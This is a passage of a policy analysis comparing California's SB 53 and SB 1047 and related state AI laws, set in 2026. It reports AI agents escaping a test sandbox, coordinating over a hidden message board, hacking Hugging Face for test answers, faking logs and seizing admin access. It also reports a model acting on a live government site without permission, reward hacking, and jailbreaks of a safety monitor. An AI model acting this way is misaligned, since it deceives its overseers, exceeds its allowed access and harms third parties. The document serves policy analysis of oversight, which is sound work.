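| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million; large fine-tuning runs; large computing clusters | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm; no release at unreasonable risk | None; developers must follow their own frameworks |
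| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down all copies it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Liability | State could seek damages and injunctions; contracts could not shift liability to customers | No new liability for harm; other laws still apply |
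| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation; no harm needed |

SB 1047 would have had courts decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. The central change in SB 53 is that they decide instead whether the developer published a plan, followed it and told the truth about it.

Suppose one company's framework promises two weeks of tests for biological weapons risk, but the company stops after three days. A competitor promises three days and completes them. Under SB 53, the first company can owe up to $1 million even if nobody is hurt, and the competitor has complied. Under SB 1047, neither would have owed a penalty until there was harm or an imminent threat, but a court could then have found both companies careless for testing only three days.

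SB 53 is therefore stricter about broken promises but does very little about inadequate ones. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. Because a company has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, it could perhaps shorten its tests and release a model before anyone outside the company knew. *Silent Revision* (2026) is a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks. SB 53 requires companies to publish material changes, but the company initially decides what is material.

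### How the bill changed in 2025

SB 53 began as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 before Senator Scott Wiener added the safety disclosures. That vote therefore can't be compared with the Senate's 32 to 1 vote for SB 1047. Wiener announced the larger version on July 9, 2025, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

| Provision | July 8 draft | July committee amendments | Final law |
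|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue needed for full duties | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Shutdown | No provision | Disclose whether the company can do it | No provision |
| Internal-use risk assessments | Published | Same | Confidential summaries |
| Casualties in a catastrophe | More than 100 | Same | More than 50 |
| Protected whistleblowers | All employees, and some suppliers' staff | Same | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents |
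| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Same | Office of Emergency Services |
| Who can change the definitions | Attorney General | Same | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |

The Assembly committee delayed the audits until 2030 to give a young auditing industry time to grow. Under the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an independent auditor would have assessed whether a developer had substantially complied with its own protocol, and would have sent the Attorney General a high-level summary within 30 days of finishing. Legislators deleted even this limited audit requirement in one round of amendments, and in the next they replaced the "safety and security protocol", which had to be specific and detailed, with the framework.

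The final law omits other details from the July draft. The draft counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" as dangerous, with no exception for human supervision. It also required a company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to explain why. The final law requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results, but not that explanation.

Winshell attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 2025), and in a later article objected to the late change in who counts as a whistleblower (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). The objection is fair for an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger but no broken law. But the gap in protection is smaller than the new definition suggests, because SB 53 makes it unlawful for a large developer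 to break its own framework, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of law.

### Who supported it

Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored Wiener's SB 53, as they had SB 1047. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor. The Assembly committee's July list of supporters included Common Sense Media and TechEquity Action.

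Chamber of Progress opposed the bill again, as did the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had said in 2024 that no clarification could fix SB 1047, now led a coalition that opposed SB 53 "unless amended". OpenAI also opposed the bill, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic had published its own proposal for transparency rules that July, and the committee cited it when adding the $100 million revenue threshold.

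Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said in a joint statement that the new law moved the state toward the principles in their report (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). This suggests that Li objected more to the content of the 2024 bill than to the idea of a state law. The Chamber's softer position suggests the same about its objections, though its coalition still wanted changes.

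### Better targeting or less protection?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explained SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma": legislators who act too early may lock in the wrong precautions, but waiting too long may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and makes them disclose the results, so that legislators will know more when they write the next law. Cuéllar, one of the report's writers, has since joined Anthropic, so the report is best read as the case made by people who helped design the approach.

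SB 53 also avoids the two most serious complaints made about SB 1047 in 2024. Developers of open-weight models aren't responsible for other people's modifications and don't have to keep the ability to shut a model down, and nearly all startups are exempt. Complying should cost little for companies that already publish safety policies, and a company with $500 million in revenue can probably afford to describe its practices truthfully.

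SB 53 dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. If a company's tests show that a new model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, SB 53 still lets the company release the model, or even publish the weights, as long as its framework allows this and it summarizes the test results honestly. Other laws might expose the company to lawsuits after an attack, and its published results would be strong evidence of what it knew.

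Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned in 2024 that publication alone would not be enough. The one-million-dollar penalty is also small, at less than 0.2 percent of any large frontier developer's yearly revenue.

Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, also noted that developers write most of the disclosures themselves. *Position* (2026) argued that tests of a model's behavior can't verify the safety claims such laws now require. If that is right, a company could follow its framework exactly, report its tests truthfully and still be wrong about whether its model is safe. The 2030 audits would not have solved this problem either, because they would only have checked whether the company had followed its protocol.

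On the whole, SB 53 is better targeted than SB 1047, though partly because it requires much less. It offers some protection against a company that lies about its precautions or abandons them, but hardly any against a company that openly takes too few.

### Compliance in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on February 5, 2026, shows how much a company can disclose. The programming model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. Hired testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat a monitor meant to block dangerous requests, and found six methods that worked on every example they had been given. Britain's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a method that, with up to 200 tries, got past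 the safeguards on 78 percent of its test requests.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that such methods would be hard to find, that it would detect many of the people who used them, and that it could fix problems quickly. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether releasing the model was reasonable. SB 53 leaves that judgment to the company, but outsiders can at least see the evidence. It is uncertain how much of that is due to SB 53, because OpenAI published system cards before the law took effect.

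The same document led to the first public dispute over compliance. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. The group read the framework as requiring special safeguards against misaligned behavior, such as deception or sabotage of safety research, for any model rated High in cybersecurity. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

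OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in future versions. It also acknowledged that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of both bills, thought the wording was not ambiguous at all.

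The system card includes evidence for both sides. OpenAI said it had monitored internal use of the model for months and found signs that it was unlikely to misbehave, but conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report on internal use. It also reported that US government testers had seen the model make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours. That progress makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept without a better test, though it does not prove long-range autonomy as the company defines it.

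SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. If the state had sued and the court had preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own might therefore not have been enough. The state would also have had to prove that the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, and developers rarely publish how many they used. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

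In September the group made a second allegation, about newer models. It said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including on loss of control, and had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). This kind of claim should be easier to settle, since anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

Outsiders can also compare the frameworks with one another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argued that detailed public assessments show each company which criteria it fails to meet and help regulators find gaps that need further rules. It also said that Europe differs in requiring companies that sign the code of practice for the EU's AI Act to supply frameworks that meet specified risk management criteria. In California, a poor assessment can embarrass a company, but the company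 does not violate SB 53 if it has described its approach and followed it.

Developers and members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential portal, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES does not have to publish anything about the incidents until 2027, when it begins annual reports that combine the cases and leave out names.

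By late 2026, Newsom's administration wanted to require more than disclosure. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July, Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. They would have the state set baseline safety standards and give officials the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also require independent testing during training, development and deployment, whereas SB 1047 had let each company choose its own tests.

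## The July 2026 OpenAI incident and what the laws would have done

SB 53 had been in force for a little over six months when AI models that OpenAI was testing hacked another company. OpenAI wanted to measure how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. It switched off the filters that normally block such behavior and ran the models as agents, programs that work through a long task without a person directing each step. It confined them to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. Apparently nobody had told them to do this, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026).

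About 1,200 agents found an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21.

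OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. In a technical report on August 26, it disclosed that in late May an internal team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents using the board but decided not to stop the test. On July 19, three days after Hugging Face's announcement, agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

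### SB 53's four categories

SB 53 and SB 1047 apply only to models above a compute threshold. The unreleased model, which Axios identified as the main driver of the intrusion, was probably large enough for both. If it was not, neither law would have applied to its actions.

SB 53 requires a developer to report four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena compared them with the facts available in July.

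| Reportable event | What happened | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, resulting in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes, meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Limited financial harm | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt | No |
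| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents got around OpenAI's controls | Arguable |

An event must satisfy three elements to fall in the fourth category. One is that the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer. In July this was hard to judge, because an agent that tries every available route to finish a task is not necessarily deceiving anyone, and OpenAI had not said whether the agents tried to hide their actions. Later evidence points toward deception. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

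The behavior must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company, so Arnold and Llerena thought the event arguably met this condition. The exclusion is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If it covered every evaluation, a developer would never have to report deception by an unreleased model that occurred during a test.

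Arnold and Llerena thought the third element, a demonstration of materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy. The attack injured nobody and did limited damage, so it was far less severe than the disasters the law describes. They also noted that most improvements in AI increase the potential consequences of its actions, so greater hacking ability alone may not satisfy this element.

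A reasonable argument on the other side is that the law's test is what an event demonstrates, not how much damage it did. Hundreds of agents acting without meaningful supervision had attacked a company and evaded their developer's control. SB 53 lists both an unsupervised cyberattack and evasion of control among the routes to catastrophe.

The state did not accept that argument. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly committee on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. Snow's opinion carries weight because his office receives the reports, but it is not a court ruling, and he testified before OpenAI published its technical report and METR described the faked logs.

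Even a mandatory report might have added little, since the law requires not much more than the date of the incident and a brief summary, and OpenAI voluntarily disclosed far more. Arnold and Llerena's more serious objection is that a developer has to report an event only if it involved deception and showed increased risk, and it often has to investigate before it can establish either one. They would require reports of unexpected behavior and security failures before anyone is hurt, and let an agency adjust the list of reportable events as it learns.

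SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks and tell the truth about them, so OpenAI could have broken the law even if it had no incident to report. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### The same facts under SB 1047

The Legislature's final text of SB 1047 defined an incident as an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" by any of four means. It required neither deception nor injury. Two of the four means fit the July attack. One was a model autonomously doing something a user had not requested. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agents to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. The other was a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and the sandbox was a technical control that failed.

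OpenAI could still have argued that the attack did not demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, since Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure like a power grid and the damage was nowhere near $500 million. The company could also have said that the escape revealed an existing danger without adding to it. SB 53's wording is easier to satisfy on that point, because an event only has to demonstrate the increased risk.

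A court would probably have been skeptical of this defense. SB 1047 required judges to interpret it liberally, and they would have been reluctant to conclude that a developer who discovered a dangerous weakness never had to report it. There is also some evidence that the agents' behavior made things worse. On July 19, another OpenAI model used material that earlier agents had left behind to give itself administrator access. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded models during training for succeeding by unintended methods, which can reinforce that behavior.

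The attack was therefore probably reportable under SB 1047, although OpenAI would have had a serious defense. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had occurred. If the June 27 alert gave OpenAI enough information, it would have had to tell the Attorney General by June 30, before the attack on Hugging Face began. If the late May sightings were already enough, the report would have been due about a month earlier.

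Most of the duties the bill imposed before a developer used a model would not have applied, because it exempted use exclusively for training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance, and OpenAI was evaluating its models. A hacking test in a sandbox normally seems reasonable, and it is hard to learn what a model can do without one. But the state could have argued that the test stopped being reasonable once staff knew agents were getting out. If a court had agreed, the bill's ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk could have applied to the test.

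The duties that began before training, and the annual audits, had no exception for evaluation. The cybersecurity duty was mainly about protecting the model from outside attacks, so it probably did not require developers to stop the model from attacking others. The duty to take reasonable care to adopt "other appropriate measures" against critical harm is a more natural basis for requiring a developer to contain its agents during tests. OpenAI would also have needed a safety protocol and the ability to shut its models down.

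To collect a penalty, the state would have had to show that OpenAI broke one of these duties and that the violation caused property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

| | SB 53 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting the attack | Not required, according to the state | Probably required within 72 hours |
| Exemption for tests | Only where a test is designed to elicit the deception | From the duties before use, if the test is reasonable |
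| Containing agents during tests | Only as the company's framework promises | Reasonable care, as far as needed to prevent critical harm |

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because there were "multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was right that several of the bill's duties applied to models under test. If he also meant that OpenAI would have had to report the attack, that is less certain, because it depends on how a court would have read the bill's wording on increased risk.

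### Would the bill have prevented the attack?

A report to the Attorney General on June 30 probably would not have stopped the attack by itself. OpenAI's staff had investigated the alert, knew much more about the test than any state lawyer, and still let it continue. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, but his office would have had only days to understand the problem and persuade a judge.

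The reporting duty might have helped indirectly. An engineer who receives an alert may decide alone that a test can continue. But if the company must decide within three days whether to report to the state, senior managers and lawyers are more likely to ask what the agents are doing.

The protocol could have done more, depending on what OpenAI put in it. If OpenAI had promised to stop any test in which agents reached the internet without permission, letting the test continue after the sightings in late May would have been a clear violation. The staff who responded to the June alert would also have had an instruction to follow. But OpenAI would have written the protocol itself, and the bill required it to describe the conditions for a full shutdown, not for stopping every kind of test. A vague protocol might have left staff free to make the same decision.

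An audit could have found that the sandbox was weak, that staff had too much discretion or that nobody was following up on warnings. But the first audit was due sometime in 2026, and not necessarily before the summer, while the state's rules for auditors were not due until 2027. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored the bill, told Mission Local that California could have started setting up mandatory audits and that companies would have had to do more to prevent losses of control. A former OpenAI employee told the newspaper that SB 1047 would have advanced state AI policy by about two years.

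Audits would have made the greatest difference after the attack. OpenAI allowed METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate, but only activity from June 26 to July 13, which left out the warnings in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had responded. SB 1047 would have given an auditor access to unredacted material and required a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls.

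SB 1047 would therefore have given OpenAI stronger reasons to contain its agents and the state a better chance of finding out what went wrong. The bill might have prevented the attack, but its text alone can't show that it would have.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed both bills, but on August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It was the first major AI laboratory to do so, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development.

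Its proposal defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This would include the attack on Hugging Face but probably not the July 19 breach of OpenAI's own systems, because OpenAI is not a third party. However, agents that can take over their developer's systems are at least as worrying.

Another case that might fall outside the definition became public in October, when Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filled out a real US government form after a practice version failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reported that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed. The model had acted on a live government website without permission, but the State Department said the episode had not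 compromised its systems. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models.

Some people suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors. Darren Kimura, who heads the AI control systems company AI Squared, said the proposed rules would force smaller developers to spend more on staff and monitoring, creating a "moat" around established companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, noted that OpenAI had used a similar argument against state rules a year earlier, when it told Newsom, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." In 2026, OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

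Kimura thought the rules might be both useful to OpenAI and necessary for safety, which seems right. The burden on small companies would depend on which developers the amendment covered. If it covered only large frontier developers, a company with less than $500 million in revenue would have no new duties. OpenAI would also have to follow the rules, although it had already paid for much of the work.

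### Outside auditors and an emergency shutoff

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside scrutiny of AI, a subject legislators had removed from SB 53. SB 813 created a system for certifying independent verification organizations, outside groups that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, created a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Judging by the governor's next step, however, no California law yet required frontier developers to let a verification organization assess their models.

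That step was Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Newsom issued on September 18. He gave the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organizations. He also told it to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by November 16, and to consider at least four:

- requiring large frontier developers to host verification organizations inside their laboratories for periodic audits
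- having those organizations verify the companies' frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with continuing checks that it works
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover losses of control like the recent ones

The order imposed none of these duties on companies. Four outside experts advised the agency, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies legal and regulatory systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

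The resulting recommendations, which Newsom released on November 18, went further than the order in several ways. Besides state safety standards, independent testing and emergency shutdowns, he proposed a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reported that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. SB 1047 would have given them 72 hours.

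The experts also tried to make auditors more independent. The state would license auditors, could revoke their licenses, and might assign them to companies instead of letting companies choose. Rif Saurous of METR described the problem to a state Senate hearing, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with laboratories so that the laboratories will keep working with them. The state would also add a surcharge to auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, which both of Wiener's bills had proposed.

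A state shutdown order would have helped little in July, because it is meant for a company that refuses to contain a dangerous model, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The wider definition of an incident looks more useful. If it had covered any serious loss of control, OpenAI might have had to report within 48 hours of seeing its agents reach the internet in May. Auditors inside the laboratory might also have questioned the decision to continue the test.

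None of the recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Newsom leaves office in January, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation once he takes over, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Becerra said he wanted to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law".

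### California sues OpenAI

On November 16, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also accused OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming to monitor its tests closely and run them in secure sandboxes.

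The complaint's title page does not mention SB 53. It cites two general laws: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. In August, other states' attorneys general had similarly told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to City & State PA (2026).

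SB 53 could still matter to the case because the ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, breaking them would also violate SB 53. But the state would then have to prove that the models exceeded the compute threshold, which the general laws don't require.

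Bonta is asking the court to order changes in how OpenAI operates, make it surrender profits from the alleged violations, and impose penalties. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gave the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted each customer OpenAI had misled as a violation. The ordered changes would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of OpenAI's size.

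OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support his point that the problem is widespread. But they do not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions, and it is easier to call a problem foreseeable when the whole industry knows about it.

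Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. In the complaint, he accuses the company of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A specific AI law would have helped him most in obtaining documents. SB 1047 would have entitled him to see the full safety protocol and the auditor's report on request, while under general law he had to open an investigation, issue subpoenas and argue over what OpenAI had to hand over.

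### Who changed their minds

Wiener at first defended the weaker law, telling KQED soon after the attack that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful", though he did not consider the work finished. By September he was telling Mission Local that people had dismissed his warnings as science fiction and that "we were right, and the critics were wrong". The attack supports him on one important point, since models did escape their developer's control and harm an outsider without being told to. But it did not come close to causing mass casualties or $500 million in damage, so it does not show how likely such a catastrophe is.

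Newsom's office did not concede that the veto was a mistake. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, said Mission Local's question ignored SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Most of the members of Congress who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 declined to comment or did not respond, though Lofgren and Khanna stood by their opposition. Khanna wanted a federal institute to regulate reinforcement learning because he considered it "the exact issue that caused" the incident. According to OpenAI's technical report, training had rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which partly supports his view. But training does not explain why the sandbox failed or why staff let the test continue after the June alert. A federal institute could have dealt with all three problems, but Congress had not created one with that power.

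## Whether a narrow law stays narrow, and what it costs

In November 2026, less than 14 months after signing SB 53, Newsom recommended adding safety standards, outside testing and a shutdown power to what was a disclosure law. People who opposed SB 1047 on principle had expected something like this. They argued that even a perfectly drafted narrow rule sets a precedent and gives some agency the job of enforcing it. Legislators and the agency would then extend the rule whenever a new problem appeared, other states would add their own, and together the rules would slow a technology whose greatest benefits may come from unplanned experiments.

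Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a leading advocate of this view. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he urged Congress to set national policy and stop the "Europeanization" of American technology rules. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accused legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". Staff at the venture capital firm run by Marc Andreessen, who had thanked Newsom for the veto, made a constitutional version of the argument. An article in Lawfare added that mistakes might be hard to undo, partly because entrenched companies have less reason to pursue technologies that would disrupt their own business.

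Dean Ball opposed SB 1047 but soon began proposing other rules. *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), which he wrote with a former OpenAI researcher, was published weeks after the veto. The two still disagreed about the bill, but they suggested ways to make developers more open. Ball's 2025 paper with Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment proposed regulating the large companies that build frontier models, much as governments regulate banks and insurers, instead of regulating models by their characteristics. Ball later advised on the Carnegie report about implementing SB 53 and now works at OpenAI. He has not endorsed SB 1047, but his proposals are hard to reconcile with the view that any rule for frontier developers will grow out of control.

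### What New York and Illinois did

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It resembled SB 1047 more than SB 53 because it would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to a July article by the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

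The amendments that New York's governor signed on March 27, 2026 brought the state's RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53. They narrowed the group of large developers by replacing a definition based on computing with SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

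Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follows the same template but adds annual audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, ten days before Hugging Face announced that it had been hacked, so the audits were not a reaction to that attack. Legislators had amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and trade secrets, according to *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also barred lawsuits by private citizens and made large developers pay for administering the law.

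| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Critical safety incident | Four categories | Same definition | Same definition |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
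| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| State body | Existing emergency office, which receives reports | New office that can make rules | Existing emergency agency, which receives reports |

The California, New York and Illinois laws define an incident identically, and Arnold and Llerena found it unclear whether the Hugging Face attack would have been reportable under any of them. New York and Illinois would make a company report much faster than California does, but only for incidents in the same four narrow categories.

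### More companies or more duties?

The startup founders who signed letters in 2024 had reason to fear that a narrow law would expand to cover more companies. So far, the frontier laws have mostly expanded by requiring more of the companies they already cover.

New York's final law fully covers fewer companies than the bill its legislature passed, and Illinois copied the law's revenue threshold. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* predicted that the New York law would apply to a handful of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Meanwhile, the duties have grown. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) described Illinois's audits as part of a shift from transparency to verification. According to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the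 developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

The thresholds will reach more companies over time even if nobody amends them. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue that triples its sales every year will pass $500 million in about 18 months. The Center for Data Innovation warned in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that an overly broad definition could impose needless rules on fairly harmless models. But the laws were meant for companies with $500 million in revenue and their own frontier models, not for typical startups.

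The prediction about agencies has partly come true. SB 53 created no new regulator, and only the legislature can change its definitions. New York created an office in its Department of Financial Services with broad powers to make and enforce rules. New York's law is not yet in force, so the extent of those powers will matter more to the objection than anything the office has done so far. Its rulemaking power lets the office correct mistakes without waiting for the legislature, but also lets it add requirements that legislators never voted on.

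The laws are also starting to regulate AI auditors. California now requires anyone who offers or conducts AI audits to register with the state, and Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a system for licensing auditors, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A small auditing firm may therefore have new duties even if it has never trained a model.

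Supporters of the current laws expect more. Ziosi and others wrote in a Carnegie report that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey called mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The institute generally favors free markets, so its approval suggests that disclosure has support well beyond the people who wanted SB 1047. But a critic could fairly point out that a "starting point" implies more rules to follow. Ziosi and others want better evaluation of models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that automates AI research, which would mostly mean heavier duties for frontier developers.

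Others want a wider scope. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) called on Congress to create a new expert agency. It argued that the government had never properly regulated the data, cloud computing and search markets on which AI depends, and was now adding quick fixes to old laws. *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* (Howell, 2026) argued that managing the risks in every industry that applies AI matters as much as managing those of frontier models. This resembles Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored how people used AI. A narrow law invites such proposals because it leaves so much out, although people would probably make them without the law.

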